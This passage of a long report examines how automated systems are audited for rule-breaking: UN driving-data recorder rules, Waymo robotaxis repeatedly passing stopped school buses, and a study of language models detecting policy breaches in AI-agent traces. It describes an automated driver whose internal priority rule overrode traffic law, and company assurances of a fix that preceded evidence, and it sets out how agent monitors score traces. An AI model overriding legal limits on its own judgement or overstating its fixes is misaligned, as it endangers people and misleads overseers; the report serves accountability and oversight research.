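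Chen and Hynd compare the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD logs time-stamped flags showing whether the automated driving system was driving, whether it prompted the person on board to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision or a severe fault. A triggering event, such as a collision or a fallback that the system starts itself, also switches on a more detailed recording of what the vehicle and its software did.

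The flag for who was in control is very important in a car that a person can also drive. If a street camera shows the car running a red light, the DSSAD can show whether the machine or the person was driving at that second. In Great Britain, as Chen and Hynd explain, this record can establish that the manufacturer or another authorised company is liable instead of the person in the car.

Fleet logs are potentially the most detailed of the three and the least standardised. They can include video, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, as well as the objects the software recognised and the path it chose. The operator normally decides what to save and for how long. An outsider has to ask for the logs, as NHTSA did when it sent Waymo questions about school buses.

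In the invented encounter used earlier to test the school-bus formulas, the car stopped for a flashing bus at second 4, was moving again by second 6 and reached the bus just after second 8, although the lights stayed on until second 10. Nobody was hurt, and the EDR would keep nothing. The DSSAD would show that the ADS had switched on at the start of the trip, but would have no record of the bus. Only the fleet logs could contain a record of the breach.

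Now suppose the car had struck a child at second 8. The EDR might still not have started. If it had, it would hold the car's speed from second 3 to second 8, which would show that the car stopped and restarted, but not whether the bus's lights were flashing. The DSSAD's images would run from second 1 to second 15 and show the lights flashing as the car pulled away. An auditor could use these images, available only because of the collision, to find that the car had failed to stay stopped.

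### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN first required a DSSAD in Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021 and covers cars that keep themselves in lane. Doherty's (2021) presentation on that work quotes the original aims for both recorders, which were to establish the cause of a crash and the status of the automated system and the driver. Neither aim requires a record of whether the car obeyed traffic law. The recorder in Regulation No. 157 mainly stored flags for events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* records that Sweden asked at a UN meeting in January 2026 whether to align this recorder with the newer provisions.

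Those newer provisions are in two texts on automated driving in general, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted both texts in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The recorder requirements are in Annex 8 of the Regulation and Annex 6 of the GTR, with some general requirements in the main text.

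A UN working group drafted the guidance that led to these requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must make a time-stamped entry when an ADS feature switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions its maker designed the ADS for, and when the system falls back to a safer state. During a triggering event such as a collision, it must also record time-series data, meaning repeated readings of how the vehicle moved and what its sensors detected.

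The March 2026 draft left blank the field for whether the recorder had to keep camera images. The working group then agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after. The final edits proposed in May, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, added the word "Mandatory" to Annex 8.

This may be the most useful part of the annex for checking conditional rules. The time-series data also cover "detected objects", the things the ADS recognised, but this list has the same weakness as the on-board law monitor described earlier: it omits any flashing lights the ADS missed. The auditor can look for the lights directly in an image. Images may become even more important as carmakers adopt end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. In a paper for the same UN group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warns that such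 systems give limited visibility into how they reach decisions and make it harder to find the cause of an accident.

The data may be stored in the vehicle or elsewhere, such as on a company's servers. Either way, under the interpretation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an outsider must be able to retrieve them through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. The entries for switching the driving system on and off must also be viewable on the vehicle's own display, but only if the vehicle has manual controls, so a robotaxi without a steering wheel doesn't have to show them to its passenger. Data-protection law can also restrict access to the time stamps. The UN forum is due to vote on the full guidance in March 2027.

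The recorder standards also include tamper protection and a minimum data retention period, according to Chen and Hynd. In February 2026, the working group agreed on wording for power and communication failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A bad crash can cut the power while the recorder is still writing data.

### Where these rules apply

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. The Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals object. It will bind the parties that have neither objected nor opted out. Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU belong to that agreement, but the United States and China do not.

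The GTR is for countries outside the 1958 system. The United States and China are parties to the 1998 agreement behind it, but a GTR does not change their law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that concludes it cannot sends the UN forum a written explanation.

In the United States, Part 563 still covers crash recorders, and the duty to report certain ADS crashes to NHTSA is separate. NHTSA has also begun updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters include data capture and reporting, and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so this update is unlikely to lead to a binding federal requirement for a DSSAD soon.

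China has moved faster. Its mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. That month, China was also preparing a broader national regulation on automated driving, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese delegate said the regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

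### Six rules and what the recorder could settle

The table below assumes an auditor has a working recorder of the kind in Regulation No. 185 but no fleet logs. The rule about remaining stationary after a collision comes from the draft GTR, and the others are ordinary traffic rules or typical duties of an ADS.

| Conditional rule | If no crash happens | If a crash happens during the encounter |
|---|---|---|
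| If the person on board does not respond to a takeover request, the ADS must bring the car to a safe stop. | Usually yes. The request and the fallback each leave an entry. | Usually yes. |
| If the car leaves the conditions its maker designed the ADS for, the ADS must hand over or fall back. | Only if the ADS noticed that it had left them. | Sometimes. Images might show heavy snow that the ADS missed. |
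| After a collision, the car must stay where it is unless an officer directs it to move. | The rule does not apply. | For the first 7 seconds. The required images then end. |
| If the traffic light is red, the car must stop before the line. | No. | Usually, if the images show the light and the line. |
| If a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, the car must stop and stay stopped. | No. | Often, if the images show the lights and the car moving off. |
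| If an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, the car must pull over and stop. | No. | In part. Images can show the lights but not the siren. |

The recorder's data is most useful for checking rules triggered by events inside the ADS. The software issues takeover requests itself, so it can log them reliably. The recorder keeps evidence of external triggers, such as a red light or a school bus, only if something else starts a recording.

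Even for a rule about takeover requests, the log must be complete to prove a breach, because a breach appears as a request with no handover or fallback after it. The same is true of a missing email approval.

The rule about leaving the designed conditions is also hard to check because the system may not detect that it has left them. Suppose an ADS is designed to drive in nothing heavier than light rain, and it misclassifies a cloudburst as drizzle. The car should hand over control or stop, but it does neither and logs no entry. An auditor could compare the DSSAD's time stamps with weather-station data if another record shows where the car was.

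### A breach without a crash

A recorder triggered mainly by collisions will probably miss most breaches that hurt nobody. Some of these breaches will still leave a detailed recording, because an ADS that detects its own mistake may start a fallback, which can itself trigger the recorder. But an ADS that illegally passes a school bus without detecting a mistake would not start a fallback in response.

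The collision trigger also biases the sample of recorded cases. The invented fleet from earlier met 12 flashing school buses and drove past 3 of them, a true violation rate of 25%. If none of those encounters ended in a crash, the DSSADs would contain no detailed recordings of them, and a violation rate of zero would be based on no cases. If one of the 3 violations ended in a crash, the recordings would show one encounter and one breach, a rate of 100%. Collecting recordings for more years would not fix this, because the detailed recordings would still cover only encounters that ended in a crash.

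The texts adopted in June require an ADS to follow traffic rules throughout a trip, but the detailed recording covers only a few seconds around a triggering event. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, quotes the draft GTR's requirement that an ADS "shall comply with traffic rules".

The Alliance supports the duty as a design goal but objects to making it a federal standard. It argues that US traffic laws vary by state and city and often call for judgement, whereas federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable. It also considers separate software versions for every jurisdiction impractical. The objection about judgement is partly valid, as the "safe distance" example showed. It is much weaker for a rule such as the Texas school-bus law, because an auditor can turn most of that law's terms into measurements.

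A regulator could still learn of a breach that caused no crash. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the work, told the UN forum that the two texts rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and reports from vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer might therefore find missed school buses in its own fleet logs and report them. An auditor checking that report will need those logs, because the mandatory recorder will probably have kept nothing.

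### The dispute over near misses

The drafters knew about part of this gap. Chen and Hynd describe the challenge of specifying data to explain near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions. The European Commission proposed starting a recording when the time to collision became too short, so a near miss could start one without any contact. Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the two are approaching each other. A car 20 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds left.

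The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* shows that the argument over the near-miss trigger intensified in late 2025. OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and their suppliers, filed a position paper on 31 October. The Commission submitted a proposal to define and apply the trigger five days later, and two more proposals on 2 December. By March 2026 the working group had moved near misses to a second phase, noting that the concept and its contribution to safety still needed clarification.

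In October 2026 the Commission offered evidence for measures of this kind. Its researchers used data from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They tested how well simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. Each measurement's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832 and following distance 0.883.

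Those scores are good, but they don't show whether the measurements would make good recording triggers. Normal driving is far more common than near misses, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many needless recordings. If a trigger fires wrongly in 1% of minutes, a robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would make six needless recordings a day, or about 1,100 in six months. At 14 seconds each, that is over four hours of video per car.

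The industry groups OICA and CLEPA make a similar objection about heavy vehicles. In a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argue that a sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive if the recorder has to store the resulting time-series data for several months. They also argue that several existing triggers, including the vehicle's last stop, do not reliably indicate a crash. They would accept a detected collision as a trigger, together with an optional trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one.

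Cost was also an issue in the parallel talks on EDRs, where regulators wanted ten readings a second instead of two to help reconstruct accidents, and industry objected to the burden of implementing the change. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 15 metres between readings at two a second and 3 metres at ten. The working group chose ten in March 2026, but notes from a June meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show that countries and industry still disagreed about recording rates.

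A proposed revision of the EDR rules from the same talks would capture some near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would start a recording when the car's automatic emergency braking system commands hard braking, even if no crash follows. This is less ambitious than a time-to-collision trigger but easier to define, because it relies on the braking system's own calculation that a collision is close. The proposal's transition dates are 2031 and 2033, so older recorders would remain common for years.

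Neither kind of near-miss trigger would reliably catch a car passing a school bus. The bus is standing to one side of the car's predicted path, so a formula based on that path gives an infinite time to collision. A formula based on straight-line distance gives about 1.3 seconds for a car moving at 8 m/s that is 10 metres short of the bus and 2 metres to its side, which might start a recording. But it would give the same figure for a car passing a parked lorry in the same way.

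The Commission's proposals and the industry's replies are about the risk of a collision. An audit of conditional rules needs recordings that start whenever a rule might apply, whether or not anyone is in danger. For the school-bus law, the recorder could save images whenever the ADS detects a stopped school bus, even if its lights appear to be off. This trigger is wider than the law's so that if the software misreads the lights, the car still saves images that the auditor can check.

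It would also require little video. If the invented fleet met 60 stopped school buses in its 10,000 trips, whether or not their lights were flashing, saving 14 seconds for each would produce 14 minutes of video. Long waits would add to this, since the recording should continue until the car has passed the bus or the lights have gone off. The method would still miss any bus that the ADS failed to recognise as a bus, so the auditor would need a separate source for those encounters.

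A new UN group is now responsible for the DSSAD. It is due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026 in The Hague, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

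## What did school-bus cameras show that robotaxi records did not settle?

If a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the recorder specified in the new UN rules will probably keep no pictures of it. The operator holds any other data the car saved. A camera on the bus records the pass without the operator's involvement. In Austin, Texas, these cameras recorded Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing school buses 24 times in about five months.

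### Atlanta, September 2025

The case began in September 2025, when the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA dates the incident to 22 September. The car, with no safety operator inside, came out of a side street facing the right side of a bus that was letting students off with its red lights flashing. It stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove down the bus's entire left side, past the extended stop arm.

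NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking the driveway the car was leaving, the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children. The positions of the vehicles partly support this explanation, because the car approached from the right and the stop arm was on the left. But the car then drove past the arm, so the explanation fits the start of the manoeuvre better than the end.

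Waymo's explanation also concerns why the car went, which is separate from whether the bus's lights were flashing. A log built only from the car's perception cannot separate the two.

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October with only one incident on record, which had been reported in the news. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

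### Austin searches its own video

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The district reviewed the footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident. Its assistant police chief said that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car passing illegally (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

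Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists the 19 violations the district had found from the start of the school year to 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo's later recall report to NHTSA dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring had caught the event, which led to no citation. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the recall report doesn't name a city and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped, so these may be two different events.

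In October, Waymo's engineers identified a software release as a cause of a rise in such events. The release, dated 20 August, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car yielding to a bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond, but the rule against holding up priority vehicles then took precedence over the law.

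Waymo could therefore diagnose a fault from its logs. The school district could not have done that from its video, but it could count violations without waiting for Waymo to disclose them.

### When was the software fixed?

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district's lawyers that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. The district took this to mean that the updates had fixed the problem, but it then counted five more violations. On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

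Those five violations do not establish that the update failed, because all five cars could still have been running the old software. According to the recall report, Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. NewsNation gives 14 November as the date of the latest violation the district had found by the time of its letter. If the cars were running the old version, Waymo's assurance was premature, but the update had not yet failed. Bus video cannot settle this because it does not show which software a car is running. NHTSA asked Waymo for the version in use at the time of every incident.

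NHTSA had also read the district's letter. Four days after the letter, the head of the agency's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated.

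Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations on the district's list. Some violations may not have produced a citation, and others may have had a different cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The August release cannot explain any that happened before it.

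### The violations after 17 November

The district recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the new software, by Waymo's account. The district concluded that the changes had not fixed the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. On 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a bus.

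Early that month the district had also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. Ekbatani quotes the district's transport director as saying two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

On those figures, the district found 19 violations in about the first 13 weeks of the school year and 5 in the next 8. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.6, or to about one a week excluding roughly three weeks of holidays. The update may well have helped, but the numbers are small and don't show how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in either period.

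The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It later added an incident from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports.

### One wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. According to NTSB's preliminary account, a school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes each way and a left-turn lane but no divider, so the exception for separate roadways did not apply.

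An empty Waymo car travelling east towards the bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the company's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

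The agent's answer was about the condition that triggers the rule. If an auditor had only a log that recorded this "No" as fact, the results for the two duties in the Texas statute would depend on how the log applied it.

| Source for the state of the signals | Duty to stop | Duty to stay stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Log that applies the "No" to the whole encounter | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Log that shows the signals on until the "No" and off afterwards | Kept | Kept |
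| Cameras on the bus | Kept | Broken |

The first log would produce vacuous compliance. The second is worse because it would lead the auditor to count a violation as a success. It would show a car that stopped for a bus, waited until the signals went off and then left.

This is the general problem with letting a system determine whether a rule's condition is met. The car acts on its assessment of the lights, and the log records that same assessment, so checking the car's actions against the log tests only whether the car was consistent. It was consistent on East Oltorf Street, where it queried a human agent and acted on the answer. The agent's involvement did not make the record independent, because the agent worked as part of the operation under audit.

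The car's raw video might have shown the lights as clearly as the bus's cameras did. If a log stores the images, the software's estimate, the question and the answer as separate entries, a later reader can use the images to determine whether the rule was triggered and whether the "No" was correct. But the operator would still hold the images, and an outsider would need a reason to request that particular minute of video.

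It is not known how many other encounters depended on a remote worker's answer. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies about remote assistance, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its criteria for when a car or remote worker may decide to pass a stopped bus, and for all video of remote assistance in the incidents under review.

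The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents the cause as settled, but NTSB describes its information as preliminary and is still determining the probable cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but investigators may also want to explain why a car that had correctly stopped needed the agent's input, and why a one-word answer was enough to send it past two extended stop arms.

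### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall had worked and what caused the later incidents. The agency reports "a large number" of incidents and says most of those it identified in its first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025.

That doesn't prove the fix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's first inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if they had become much less frequent.

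NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but the public figures don't show which incidents it counted. Austin's list up to mid-January has 19 violations before the remedy date and only 5 after it, so NHTSA's count must include incidents from later months, other places or Waymo's own files. NHTSA also asked Waymo about any car that passed a bus just beginning to extend its stop arm, which may not be illegal in every state. The total and the number that came from Waymo are both confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Public counts can also be out of date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, still gives 19 for Austin, the figure in the district's letter a year earlier.

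A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but this one was still open in late November, and the agency has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate.

The 12 January video contradicts the claim that Waymo's cars always stayed stopped for school buses after 17 November. An outsider still can't tell whether the update repaired the fault in the recall report. That fault made cars drive on to get out of a bus's way, whereas the car on East Oltorf Street drove on after a person told it that the bus had no active signals. This violation would have happened even if the update had worked exactly as Waymo described.

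### Waymo's defence

Waymo replied to the recall query that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports the same statement and adds that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns.

If the statement is accurate, it is real evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus had a camera and the district was looking for Waymo cars. It is much weaker evidence elsewhere, because a citation requires someone to record the car, report it to the police and persuade them to act. A city without bus cameras might issue no citations however the cars behave. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. The district's own footage from the autumn of 2026 would be a better test than the number of citations.

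Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that he was confident the cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. In December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company had made that comparison with human drivers specifically about its updated software.

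Human drivers set a low standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles, and Blad quotes a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide.

Austin's school-bus cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars made 24 of them in roughly that time, or 0.7%. They did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% (about 1 in 150) of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share. The estimate may be slightly unfair to Waymo because the district searched its video specifically for Waymo cars. It also covers the months before the update, so it can't be used to test the claim Waymo made in December.

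In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He adds that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. The licence comparison is too harsh, since one person drives far less than a fleet. But he also notes that only about 2% of the human drivers caught in Austin reoffend, whereas Waymo's software kept breaking the rule after repeated citations.

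Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and Michigan Public notes that two independent analyses support the company's claim to be safer. But a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still break a particular law more often, so the crash figures don't show how well Waymo's vehicles follow school-bus laws.

### Cameras aimed at the trigger

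Austin's system worked as an audit partly because the district controlled the cameras, so Waymo could not choose which encounters to keep or decide what state the bus's lights had been in. It also worked because the cameras film vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out, whether or not there is a crash or the car recognizes the bus.

A bus camera travels with the bus that triggers the rule, but other outside cameras have only some of these advantages. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, investigators used footage from a school surveillance camera alongside the car's own video, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school*. A fixed camera like that is independent but covers only one place, and investigators knew which minute to watch because there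 had been a collision. The Atlanta video depended on someone filming at the right moment.

A bus camera could not have shown investigators the question to Michigan or the answer. They needed the bus footage to establish that there was a violation and Waymo's records to explain it. Texas law requires drivers to stop when the signal is flashing, but the bus cameras capture cars that pass while the arms are extended, so they could also miss a car that passes after the lights come on and before the arms are out.

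Uneven coverage is a larger limit. Koopman attributes the concentration of reports in Austin to its school-bus cameras, and says that reports from Atlanta depend on observers seeing a violation happen. The Los Angeles school district told *Education Week* that it had no documented incidents. An auditor who doesn't know how the district would have detected an incident cannot tell whether the cars there obeyed the law or nobody was recording.

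Austin's school-bus cameras are designed to ticket cars that break the law, so a Waymo car that stops and waits properly may leave no record. The district can therefore count violations but not calculate how often the cars obey. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. If Waymo takes that number from its cars' logs, the count will omit every bus the cars failed to recognise.

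## What do the records of AI agents contain, and how accurately can breaches be found in them?

A self-driving car must detect from its sensors whether a bus's lights are flashing, and if it gets this wrong, its log can repeat the mistake. An AI agent acts by sending commands to software, and the harness, the program that runs the agent and passes on these commands, can copy each one into the trace. If the agent sends an email, for example, the address in the command determines whether the email leaves the firm, whatever the agent believed. What an auditor can check depends on which fields the harness copies and how the auditor reads them.

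### One email, field by field

Suppose Rosa Lind asks her firm's agent to send the March invoice to Dana at Birch Supplies. The agent looks up Dana's address, gets Rosa's approval and sends the email. The table shows what a good trace would contain about this email and, for each field, a rule that an auditor could not check without it.

| Field | Entry in the trace | Rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
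| User's message | Rosa asks for the March invoice to go to Dana at Birch Supplies | If the user has not named a person, do not email them. |
| Who acted | The agent | Any rule that binds the agent but not Rosa |
| Tool call and time | Send email, 09:14:31 | If an email is the day's fiftieth, stop and ask. |
| Arguments | To dana@birch.example, with a file whose fingerprint is 7c1e | If a file is going outside the firm, get approval first. |
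| Result | The mail server accepted the email | If an email fails, tell the user. |
| Approval | Grant 204, from Rosa at 09:14:20, for that address and fingerprint | If a file is going outside the firm, get approval first. |
| Policy version | P-7, version 3 | Any rule that changed during the audit period |

The arguments are the details that go with a command, and without them an auditor can't tell, for example, whether an email went to someone outside the firm. Some real logs omit them. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding breaches in 900 agent traces. For 300 of these, the logs gave each tool's name but not its arguments, though the tools' replies contained some of the missing details. A draft internet standard on agent authorization could allow the same omission because, as Zhao points out, its seven minimum audit fields include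 the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient.

The approval field needs to record more than a user's confirmation. In one of Zhao's invented log entries, the agent emails a file to a press address and records only that the user clicked to confirm in the chat window. Under the draft standard, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The entry shows that the interface logged a click under that user's account, but P-7 requires a grant, and the authorization server has none.

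Another of Zhao's entries has no grant and no reference number shared with other records, and the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. The agent may or may not have had approval, so the verdict for that email is undecidable.

Zhao also wants the trace to identify the model, the tool definitions and the version of controls such as the approval step. Austin's bus cameras could not show which software a Waymo car was running, but an agent's trace can record the equivalent information in a few characters.

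Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers log still more, including the agent's reasoning, the plans it rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. An auditor can check P-7 without any of that, because the rule depends only on whether approval came before the agent sent the email. Fuller logs also increase the security risk. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can attract attackers because they may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters.

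### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under Annex III, while one that only emails invoices probably falls outside both annexes.

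In the European Commission's copy of *Article 12*, the logs are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guidance notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record for other systems. A provider could therefore argue that a log without email recipients satisfies Article 12, even though nobody could use it to check P-7.

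Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Six months is short for an audit, because if a firm kept its logs only that long, an auditor who began in October would find none from March.

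None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so many may not stay exempt for long.

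The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to retain all the data the Office needs to assess compliance. This power covers the systems the Office supervises, which include many agents built by the same company as the underlying model, and it could matter more to an audit than the six-month minimum.

Two technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the international standard as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's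 publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the first deadline. The European standard is not specific to any sector, so it may not specify which arguments an email agent has to log.

### Three ways to look for a breach

An auditor with good traces can write a script, a short program that looks for particular tool calls and compares their fields. The P-7 function shown earlier is one. A script takes almost no compute to run and returns the same result every time, but someone has to write one for each rule.

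A language model can instead read the whole trace along with the rule, written in plain English. This needs no programming, but traces are long, and the model has to reread each one for every new rule.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested a third method, in which one model reads each trace once, without seeing any rule, and writes a factual summary called a ledger. Later, a model receives a rule and the ledger, but not the original trace, and decides whether the agent broke the rule. This suits regulators, who often learn what to ask only after an incident.

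### How the test worked

The 900 traces came from three existing benchmarks, 300 from each. SHADE-Arena has long office-style tasks involving email, spreadsheets, bookings and payments. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and in the telecom part of τ²-bench they help customers with phone problems. A typical SHADE-Arena trace was about 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with under 4,000 for the other two.

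Nagarajan and colleagues wrote several kinds of rule for these traces:

- Some rules forbid one completed action, such as deleting a file or cancelling a reservation. A second version of each leaves out the names of the software tools.
- Others depend on several facts. To check "do not email anyone whose address does not appear in the user's messages", the reader has to compare the email with the request.
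- Pairs of nearly identical rules differ in a small edit that may reverse the correct verdict, such as moving a spending limit from one cent above the largest purchase to one cent below it.

Scripts determined the correct verdicts from the tools' recorded results, so the verdicts did not depend on another model's output. The main reader was Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The comparison also included a 31-billion-parameter version that read the whole trace.

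Each reader gave every trace a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The study measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen breach scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant trace, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three breaches score 9, 6 and 2 and two compliant traces score 5 and 1, the breach scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

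### The results

The table gives the average AUC for each kind of rule. In the last row, the 12B model reads a list of tool calls, addresses, amounts and other identifiers that a script has extracted from the trace.

| What the model read | SHADE-Arena, one action | SHADE-Arena, several facts | τ-bench, one action | τ-bench, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in prose (12B) | .882 | .777 | .938 | .825 |
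| Whole trace (12B) | .881 | .706 | .830 | .823 |
| Whole trace (31B) | .923 | .713 | .929 | .905 |
| List extracted by script (12B) | .802 | .624 | .963 | .496 |

On SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts (second column), the small model scored .777 with a summary, while the larger model scored .713 with the whole trace. The larger model did better on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules and on τ-bench's rules that involve counting orders or adding up payments.

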